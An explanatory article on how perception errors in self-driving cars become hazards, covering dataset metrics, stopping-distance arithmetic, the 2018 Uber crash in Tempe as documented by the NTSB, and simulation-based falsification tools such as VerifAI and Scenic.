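# Testing the perception of self-driving cars in simulation: which errors become hazards

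## How a perception error becomes a crash, or does not

A self-driving car steers and brakes based on what its sensors detect. Its perception model is the software that uses camera, lidar or radar data to work out which objects are on the road, where they are and how fast they are moving. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves. Perception models make mistakes such as missing pedestrians, detecting cars on empty road and placing trucks a few metres from their true position.

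Engineers look for these mistakes with two kinds of test. In a dataset test, they run the model on recorded frames and compare its output with the ground truth, the correct description of each scene. In a closed-loop test, they use the model's output to drive a real or simulated car and watch for collisions and other problems. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because several steps lie between a wrong label on an image and a car hitting someone.

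### From one camera frame to the next

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, planning and control. Suppose the car under test, called the ego vehicle, is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The front camera captures a frame, and the perception model returns a box around the pedestrian, with a position. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed from the perception model's output, finds that the path is blocked and requests braking. The control module turns that request into a brake command, the tyres grip, and the car begins to slow. A twentieth of a second later, the camera captures another frame, with the car slightly closer to the pedestrian and moving more slowly.

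If the perception model misses the pedestrian in the first frame, the planner receives a scene with no pedestrian and holds the car's speed. In the next frame, the pedestrian is about 70 cm closer. The pedestrian now fills more of the image, which may help the model, but the car has less road to stop in. Because the model's output affects its next input, small errors can also build up over many frames.

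Some self-driving cars have no separate perception output. They use an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering, braking or a path. As in cars with separate perception, the output moves the car, which changes what the sensors detect next.

A recording has no such loop. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "offline" from "online" tests by where the inputs come from. In an offline (dataset) test, the frames exist before the model runs. If a human driver braked for the pedestrian during the recording, the recorded car slows down whether or not the model under test detects them.

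### How a dataset test scores detections

For a perception model that detects objects, the standard dataset score is average precision. The survey *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022) sets out how it works. The tester first decides whether a predicted box A matches a ground-truth box B, usually by their overlap, or "intersection over union":

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

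This is the area (or volume) that the boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an overlap of exactly 0.5. If the overlap passes a chosen threshold, the prediction is a true detection. A prediction that matches nothing is a false detection, and a ground-truth box that no prediction matches is a missed one. Two ratios follow:

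precision = true detections / all predictions

recall = true detections / all ground-truth objects

A detector that outputs eight boxes, six of them correct, for ten pedestrians has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6. Each box also has a confidence value, and the tester chooses the minimum confidence for a box to count. When this threshold is lowered, more boxes count, so recall goes up while precision tends to go down. Average precision is the area under the lightly smoothed curve of precision against recall, and ranges from 0 to 1. Papers report its mean over all object classes, called mAP.

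Datasets differ in how they calculate mAP. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, introduced a widely used collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and labelled at two frames per second. They match boxes by the distance between centres on the ground, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and average the results. They use distance because pedestrians have such small footprints that a slightly misplaced prediction may not overlap the true box at all. A broader nuScenes score gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing.

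That velocity is the velocity of the other road users. Neither score uses road grip or the ego vehicle's own speed, although nuScenes supplies the speed in separate files. Neither can account for the planner's response, because the test has no planner. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

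Overlap and position error also do not measure the direction of an error. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw two wrong boxes for the same truck that have identical overlap and position error. One of them places the truck's rear end farther from the ego vehicle than it is, and only that box overstates the room available to the planner.

Timing may be the most serious omission from average precision, which treats each video frame as a separate picture. A detector that finds an object in every other frame can score the same as one that misses it for the first half of its time in view. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) deleted a working detector's first five detections of every object. Its mean average precision (mAP) fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while its average delay in finding an object, by their measure,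 rose from 9.0 frames to 13.8. At 20 frames a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels 3.3 m in the extra 4.8 frames.

According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes rules count pedestrians only within 40 m and vehicles only within 50 m. These ranges are reasonable for city streets (the recording cars averaged 16 km/h) but too short for a motorway, since the stopping distance at 70 mph is 96 m, according to Oxfordshire County Council's *Cut your speed*.

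### Hazards and safety violations

A hazard is behaviour of the whole vehicle that could cause harm in the situation it is in. ISO 21448, the international standard on cars that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, also defines hazards at the level of the vehicle. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, stress that omissions, such as failing to adjust speed or distance, make up an important share of hazardous behaviour.

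"Safety violation" is a narrower term than "hazard". It means a measured breach of a stated safety requirement in a test, such as a collision or a lane departure. A car that keeps driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian it has not detected is already a hazard, but if the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb in time, a test that counts only collisions records no violation.

A perception error affects safety through what the vehicle does next. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) therefore call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by triggering an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. A phantom car in a neighbouring lane, outside the ego vehicle's path, may not affect that decision.

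When a false alarm places a nonexistent object in the car's own lane, the car brakes and may be hit from behind. This is fairly unlikely on a motorway. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h a one-second false alarm leads to a severe rear-end collision only if the following car is less than 20 m back. They therefore set false alarms aside in their motorway study and concentrated on missed objects.

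### Ten missed frames

The distance that a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration under braking. The first term is the road covered before the brakes bite, the second the road covered while they work. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 m.

These are ordinary values. Chalkdust's *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong* gives the braking distance in the Highway Code, the British rules of the road, as v²/20 feet, where v is the speed in miles per hour. This implies a deceleration of about 6.6 m/s², whatever the vehicle weighs. Tyres grip less on a wet road, so the example below assumes 4 m/s² there. Kaul and colleagues allow an automated car a reaction time of 0.3 s from sensor to brake. Human drivers average 1.5 s, according to research that the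 road-safety charity Brake cites in *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*.

Now suppose the car's detector runs at 20 frames a second and misses a pedestrian in the first ten frames where they are visible. The pedestrian stands still, and the car can only brake. The ten frames last half a second, during which the car travels another 6.9 m at full speed.

| Pedestrian first visible at | Road | With no misses | With ten misses | Braking needed after ten misses |
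|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | dry, 7 m/s² | stops 19.3 m short | stops 12.3 m short | 3.7 m/s² |
| 40 m | wet, 4 m/s² | stops 8.9 m short | stops 2.0 m short | 3.7 m/s² |
| 22 m | dry, 7 m/s² | stops 1.3 m short | hits at 32 km/h | 11.9 m/s² |
| 22 m | wet, 4 m/s² | hits at 31 km/h | hits at 41 km/h | 11.9 m/s² |

A test on a dataset with every frame labeled counts ten missed detections in each row. If the dataset had labels only twice a second, as nuScenes does, the test would count about one. The nuScenes validation set has roughly 122,000 annotated objects within range, so even ten misses would be fewer than one in ten thousand objects.

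In the first row, the detector's error reduces the car's safety margin, but nobody would notice. In the third, the error causes the collision. In the last, even a perfect detector would not have prevented the impact, because the car was going too fast for how far it could see. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* tells British drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. If the planner obeyed this rule and slowed the car to 30 km/h, the detector could miss the same ten frames on the same wet road and the car would still stop 5 m short.

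The result in the second row is sensitive to the assumption about tyres. According to Oxfordshire County Council's page, braking takes twice as long in the wet, which would mean a deceleration of 3.5 m/s² instead of 4. The car would then hit the pedestrian at about 11 km/h, so a small change in the assumption turns a pass into a failure even though the detector's output is the same.

The last column of the table comes from solving the stopping formula for a, with d now the distance that remains when the detector finally finds the pedestrian:

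a = v²/(2(d − v·t))

If the braking required exceeds the grip available, the car hits the object. Kaul and colleagues extended this reasoning to moving objects to build their measure of missed objects, and applied it to three detection systems on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. The rest are only potentially dangerous, because the method ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it flagged as critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues say their measures do not replace closed-loop testing.

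The effect of missed detections depends on their order and on the planner, as well as on their number. If the ten misses in the dry-road example, with the pedestrian at 22 m, fall on alternate frames, the detector finds the pedestrian in the second frame. The car then loses 0.7 m instead of 6.9 m and stops with about half a metre to spare. This assumes a planner that brakes on a single detection, which many designers would avoid for fear of false detections. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a set of pedestrian and cyclist scenarios for the driving simulator CARLA, requires detection in three consecutive frames before the car may brake. Under that rule, the car cannot brake until the alternating misses end, and it hits the pedestrian at almost 50 km/h, which could be fatal.

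### How often errors meet dangerous situations

The table covers one pedestrian. For a whole fleet, Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error leads to a collision. Using drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate that a car is in such a situation about a fifth of the time, typically because the car ahead is braking or the gap to it is closing.

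Their multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, which is doubtful in bad weather because heavy rain can both spoil a camera image and lengthen the braking distance. The model also treats every frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as a hundred misses of five frames each. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and the example above shows that it is a large one.

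*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models how the harm from perception failures depends on location and speed. In the model, a given probability of failure does more harm on open road than at intersections when cars drive fast, but less when they drive slowly.

Dataset scores give an engineer some information about safety, because a detector that misses fewer pedestrians overall will probably also miss fewer of those directly in front of the car. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found common detection scores to be highly correlated with driving performance in closed-loop tests. Liao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 in magnitude between mAP and the collision rate in simulation, and 0.81 for the broader nuScenes score. When they added a term that penalises boxes for leaving part of an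 object uncovered on the side facing the car, the figure rose to 0.93. A score can therefore rank detectors rather well without showing whether a particular run of ten misses will hurt anyone.

### What each kind of test costs

Dataset tests are easy to repeat. Most of the work is in the labeling, which annotators do once (1.4 million boxes for nuScenes). Researchers can then use the same labels to test any number of detectors.

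A closed-loop test in a simulator has to compute the traffic, the sensor images and the car's motion afresh for every run, because the model's output affects everything that happens next. Ul Haq and colleagues spent around 350 hours simulating a little over 700 scenarios, about half an hour each. (A scenario is a traffic situation with a specified road, weather, road users, starting positions and speeds.) But a tester can rerun the 22 m case and change only the grip of the road.

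Nobody can do that on a real road, and nobody may drive a car at a real pedestrian to find out whether it stops. Waiting for dangerous situations to occur would take too long. According to the accident statistics that Oboril and colleagues use, drivers on German motorways cause one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of driving. A single test car that drove as well as those drivers would have to run day and night for nearly fifteen years, on average, to cause one.

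## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lights. The car was a Volvo XC90 with driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

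The car's own data show that it first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 107 m away. These figures come from the fullest account of the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Some early commentary wrongly treated the crash as a failure to detect her. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), which appeared about two months after the crash, started from that assumption and tried other object detectors on the dashcam video.

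### The last six seconds

Uber's software tracked each object around the car, labelled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" (unknown), and then predicted where it would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the prediction combined the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) with a typical goal for its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane.

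When the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle (from radar) | first detection | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | none, treated as a new object | stationary |
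| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | dropped | stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | in use | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | switches several times between vehicle and other | dropped at each switch | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | dropped | stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | in use | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | other | dropped | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
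| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | dropped | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

Near the end, the car slowed slightly for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the pedestrian.

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, yet until 1.2 seconds before impact the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The software could have detected her sideways movement from a few consecutive positions, but it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed how it classified her.

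Keeping the object's history would not necessarily have been enough while the label was wrong. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the system used the history, but it still predicted a path along the left lane. The goal attached to the label evidently outweighed a second of sideways movement.

Correctly labeling the pedestrian would have helped only if the software had kept that label. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had told investigators that they encountered people doing so. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk. Its later analysis treats classification and prediction as separate problems, because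 the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing there.

The planner could also have slowed the car when the labels kept changing. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between speed and accuracy in automated vehicles, argues that slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe on the empty road and would quite likely have saved her. The car was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and by the stopping formula, steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

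Unstable classification also occurred in the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi hit and dragged a pedestrian. According to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, then stopped tracking the person two seconds before impact and classified them only intermittently. Unlike in Tempe, another car had just struck the pedestrian.

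### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the unknown object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was meant to take over. The car gave the operator no audible alert when the delay began.

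If the danger remained after the second was up, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alert and began the gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 65 km/h. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

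The recorded speeds imply that about 22 m remained when the software registered the emergency. Stopping in that distance required braking at about 8.4 m/s², which was above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the 9.0 m/s² that the Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Uber's 5 m/s³ limit on how quickly braking could build up was even more restrictive. At that rate the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. With the same limits but no one-second delay, the car would probably still have hit her, at 50 to 55 km/h.

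Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

### What a frame-by-frame score would register

If annotators had turned the car's recording into a dataset, with "pedestrian" as the ground truth in every frame, the software's label would have been wrong every time. A detection score would have counted a missed pedestrian in each frame and a false vehicle or bicycle in many of them, so a dataset test could have detected part of the fault.

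Average precision could not have measured the damage done by the label switching. For example, a detector might label an object "vehicle" in ten of 20 frames and "other" in the rest, with the same boxes and confidence values whatever the order of the labels. Average precision is the same whether the label switches once or alternates every frame. But Uber's software drops the object's history once in the first case and 19 times in the second, where it never has two consecutive positions to work with.

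Scoring whole tracks may not solve this. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested a roadside system by comparing the most frequent label on each track with the true one. The system got 47 of 48 tracks right, even though its label could change several times within a track. The paper suggests giving the classifier a longer memory. Some tracking scores penalise changes of identity, but they don't measure what the prediction software does after a change.

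Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian matters if the car brakes anyway. In Tempe the label mattered a great deal, because it determined the predicted path and the car did not brake. They cite the crash as a case of decision-making that could not cope with realistic perception errors, and argue that whether perception or decision-making is adequate depends on the other.

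No frame score would show the late braking, because it depended on rules in the planner. A test on the camera images alone would have missed even more, because the pedestrian becomes visible in the forward video only about two seconds before impact. By then the car could no longer have stopped within Uber's limits. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility there was considerably better than it appears in the video.

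### The operator, the factory brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. It found that her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving, including from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time.

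Uber's design depended on that response. As contributing causes, the Board listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. In autumn 2017 Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely checked the video recordings of operators. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the self-driving group had no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety division.

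Smart Cities Dive, citing a report in The Information, reported that an Uber manager, Robbie Miller, had warned of problems in an internal email days before the crash. Miller wrote that test cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and criticised the operators' training.

The Board also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber's group was not criminally liable.

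The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brake module could not choose between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle. The system braked without delay, 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact and only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

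Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it did not test perception. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove a standard XC90 on a test track at the crash speed, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This makes Volvo's result more credible, because the car had to detect the dummy with its real sensors.

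### Uber's simulation of the crash

Uber changed its software after the crash. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer waited one second before emergency braking, and it would brake to soften a collision it could not prevent. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking force could increase, to 20 m/s³, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

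When the NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran the September 2018 version of its software on the crash. Uber reported that the software correctly classified the pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing, and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. According to Uber, this would have prevented the crash.

The two NTSB documents describe Uber's simulation differently. The automation report calls it a simulation "of the sensor data from the crash", while the final report refers to the circumstances of the crash, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. If Uber replayed the recorded sensor data, the simulation tested whether the new software would label the pedestrian correctly. But recorded data do not change when the simulated car brakes, so from that point the simulation needs simulated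 sensor data or an assumption about what the software would have detected.

Neither account mentions a comparison run with the old software. The new version contained other changes, so the result does not show which repair would have been enough.

### What a closed-loop test would have needed

The most obvious requirement for a simulation of the crash is a pedestrian who crosses several lanes away from a crosswalk, at night, pushing a bicycle, in front of a car travelling at about 70 km/h. Uber had reason to think of a similar scenario, because it used motorised pedestrian dummies on a closed course to train its operators for people crossing in the middle of a block.

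That scenario alone might not have exposed the fault. Slides from QCon London (2018), a software conference, show two kinds of simulation for self-driving cars: one runs recorded sensor data through the perception software, and the other uses a game engine to supply the perception output directly. A game engine that reported a steady "pedestrian" in every frame would have given Uber's software an unbroken history, so the software might have predicted the crossing, braked and passed the test despite the fault.

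The test therefore needed labels that changed as they did on the road. A tester could produce them by running the real perception software on sensor data that was realistic enough, or by inserting errors, for example from a statistical model in which errors are correlated over time. The test also had to include the prediction software, the one-second delay and the braking limits.

The simulation also had to assume that the operator would not intervene. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but in a road test, an attentive operator brakes for a pedestrian before anyone can find out whether the software would have braked. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended that the company consistently require software to pass offline tests and a set of test-track scenarios before it went on the road.

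Crash records are one source of such scenarios, although a collection built from them can easily leave out the Tempe crash. *TRACE* (2026) rebuilds real crashes in the CARLA simulator from US government reports, but its test scenarios include only crashes between two vehicles, and the Uber car hit a pedestrian. Driving logs are another source, and Uber described in an engineering article how it searched its own for variations in pedestrian behavior and used them to design simulations.

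With a simulation of the crossing, a tester could repair one fault at a time. One run would hold the label at "bicycle", another would keep the pedestrian's tracking history each time the label changed, a third would add crossing the road as a possible goal, and a fourth would remove the delay before braking. If the car still hit the pedestrian, its speed at impact would show how much the repaired fault had contributed.

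## Searching for the misclassifications that defeat an emergency brake

After a crash like the one in Tempe, testers know which scenario to simulate. To find a failure before it causes a crash, they have to find both a dangerous situation and a perception error that makes the car fail in it. They can't try every combination, because the number of possible 1,000-by-600-pixel colour images alone has more than four million digits.

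*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a method that narrows the search. Cyber-physical systems are machines controlled by software, such as cars, and falsification means searching for a run that breaks a requirement. The paper is an early formal statement of the idea that a misclassification matters when it makes the whole system break its specification. Its test case is an automatic emergency brake with a camera and a classifier, a neural network that labels each image as, for example, "car" or "no car". The method is compositional because it analyses the classifier and the rest of the car separately, then combines the results.

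### A requirement with a margin

A computer can only check a requirement that someone has written down exactly. Dreossi and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The requirement that the car always stays at least a distance τ from an obstacle becomes

G(dist(t) ≥ τ)

where G, for "globally", means that the condition holds at every moment of the run. The notation also has operators for "eventually" and "until", and each can carry a time limit.

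A simple pass or fail gives a search no direction, because a car that stopped 5.1 m from the obstacle and one that stopped 50 m away both pass. Signal temporal logic therefore also gives each run a number, its robustness. For this requirement it is the smallest margin over the run:

ρ = min over t of (dist(t) − τ)

If τ is 5 m and the car comes no closer than 7 m, the robustness is 2. If it stops 4 m away, the robustness is −1, which is a safety violation without a collision. A search program can change the scenario slightly, run it again and keep the changes that lower the robustness.

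Whether a run counts as a failure can depend on the time limit. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 within that time and passes, with a robustness of about 0.4, although the car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards. Another reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark and fails, with a robustness of about −0.2.

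In the braking example, robustness measures distance, not harm. If the simulation ends at impact, collisions at 10 km/h and 50 km/h both score −5.

### Two imaginary classifiers

The tester first simulates the car without any images, using an imaginary classifier that is always right, and records which of many combinations of starting speed and distance meet the requirement. The tester then repeats the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong. The combinations that meet the requirement with the first classifier but not with the second form the "region of uncertainty".

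The tester turns to the real classifier only after this, and looks for images in that region that it misclassifies. The tester then replays those errors in the full simulated system. If the car breaks the requirement, the search has found a counterexample. If not, the method updates the region and searches again, until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stationary obstacle and must stay at least 5 m from it throughout a five-second run. With the reaction time and braking of the earlier dry-road example, the car needs 20.7 m to stop. With a perfect classifier, it keeps the required distance if the obstacle is at least 25.7 m away at the start. With a classifier that is always wrong, the car never brakes and covers 69.4 m in five seconds, so the obstacle must be at least 74.4 m away at the start.

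| Obstacle at | Robustness, perfect classifier | Robustness, always-wrong classifier | Can the classifier decide the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | −5.7 | −54.4 | no, the car always fails |
| 40 m | +14.3 | −34.4 | yes |
| 80 m | +54.3 | +5.6 | no, the car always passes |

(The large negative values arise because the calculation lets the car drive on through the obstacle.)

Even inside the region, most single errors do not make the car violate the requirement. The outcome depends on whether the classifier detects the obstacle before the car is 25.7 m away. A car that starts 40 m from the obstacle has 14.3 m to spare and travels 0.7 m per frame at 20 frames a second, so the classifier can miss the first 20 frames and the car still meets the requirement. If the car starts at 26 m, one missed frame is enough to cause a violation.

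The method needs its last step because a misclassified image of an obstacle at 40 m shows only that the car may lose 0.7 m, not whether it will lose another 14 m.

### A parked car and a cow

For their first experiment, Dreossi and colleagues modelled a car with an emergency brake in Simulink, a program for simulating engineering systems. The car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 64 km/h from up to 60 m away, and it had to avoid a collision. Radar measured the distance to anything within 30 m. Beyond that range, the brake relied on the camera and its classifier for an early warning.

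Dreossi and colleagues tested two well-known image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Both had been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, rather than on driving data. The researchers pasted pictures of cars onto a photograph of a desert road and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. This reduced the space of possible images to a three-dimensional cube, from which they took 1,000 evenly spread samples.

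They then interpolated between the samples to get a simple, approximate map of where each network fails. On 300 further images, the map differed from AlexNet's results 8.7% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time. It still showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise those in either lane. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes overall.

The researchers used the map to choose which images to try in the region of uncertainty. With a dim image of a car in the middle of the road, AlexNet's error led to a collision from 40 km/h and 40 m, with a robustness of −24.60. Two other starting points, 43 km/h at 45 m and 50 km/h at 56 m, gave −23.86 and −24.38. Three more candidates were harmless, with robustness between 7.40 and 9.93. One of these had the same speed as the first collision and started only 5 m farther away, at 45 m.

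The most convincing result came when Dreossi and colleagues changed only the image. They kept the speed and distance of the 43 km/h collision but moved the pictured car to the side of the road, where their map predicted that AlexNet would recognise it. The robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09, and there was no collision. The same change to the 50 km/h case raised the robustness from −24.38 to 12.41.

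By contrast, the search found one image that Inception-v3 misclassified among a cluster that it classified correctly. The other car was 4.88 m away in that image. At that distance the brake uses radar instead of the classifier, so the error did not affect braking.

These collisions also depend on the controller in the Simulink model. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the worked example, a car at 40 km/h stops in 14.5 m, so a radar with a 30 m range would have been enough to prevent the first collision without the camera. The simulated controller must have braked later or more gently than the worked example assumes.

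Another weakness is that each Simulink test paired a starting speed and distance with only one generated image. An extended version of the paper added an experiment in which the camera images change as the car moves. The experiment used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, with a car that steers along a fixed route and brakes when a small neural network detects a cow. Dreossi and colleagues trained the network on 80% of about 1,000 road images, and it classified 95% of the rest correctly.

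They then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 m, its rotation, and the amount of red in the image. The search found a cluster of misclassified images and an isolated one. When they ran simulations with these images, most ended with the car hitting the cow, though they do not give a count. They skipped the two imaginary classifiers here, so this experiment supports searching over a few meaningful features more than it supports using the region of uncertainty.

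### The region belongs to the whole car

The region of uncertainty depends on the road, the speed, the controller and the length of the run. The tester works it out before using the real classifier, so it does not depend on that classifier. The table below changes the worked example one or two steps at a time. In the rows with radar, the car also brakes for anything within 30 m, after the same reaction time of 0.5 s.

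| Change to the example | Always fails below | Always passes above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.7 m | 74.4 m |
| speed of 30 km/h | 14.1 m | 46.7 m |
| wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 36.1 m | 74.4 m |
| run of ten seconds | 25.7 m | 143.9 m |
| radar, dry road | 25.7 m | 25.7 m |
| radar, wet road | 36.1 m | 68.4 m |

When the car has radar and the road is dry, the region disappears, and no classifier error can make the car violate the requirement. The region returns on a wet road because the car can no longer stop within 30 m. A supplier who tested the camera only with radar on a dry road could therefore wrongly conclude that its mistakes were harmless.

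The upper boundary is partly an artifact of ending the simulation after ten seconds, since a car that never brakes will eventually reach any obstacle.

The two imaginary classifiers must also be the best and worst cases. That assumption is reasonable for a brake that only has to respond to an obstacle ahead, since nothing is worse than never detecting the obstacle, but it is doubtful for more complicated software. Uber's test car discarded a pedestrian's tracking history each time her label changed, so a label that kept switching between right and wrong could be more dangerous than one that was always wrong. A tester who simulated only the two extremes might mark such a situation as safe and never search it.

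### VerifAI and Scenic

Two of the three authors later helped build a general toolkit, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*. They argue that writing a formal specification for perception is extremely difficult, if not impossible, so VerifAI tests perception through a requirement on the whole vehicle. As in the earlier work, it searches over features such as positions and colours instead of pixels.

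The user supplies a simulator, a car and a requirement. VerifAI picks a scenario, runs it, computes the robustness and stores any failure in a table for later analysis. Some of its search methods ignore earlier results, for example by picking scenarios at random. Others use the robustness of earlier runs to choose the next scenario.

In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when they were less than 15 m away. VerifAI could vary the positions and directions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Few testers would have thought of that combination, and developers can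 use it to choose which images to add to the training data.

The scenarios are written in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a family of traffic situations and how likely each one is. According to *Scenic* (2020), researchers have applied the language to a Boeing aircraft navigation system as well as to cars. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extended VerifAI to support Scenic programs in which road users also act and interact during the run.

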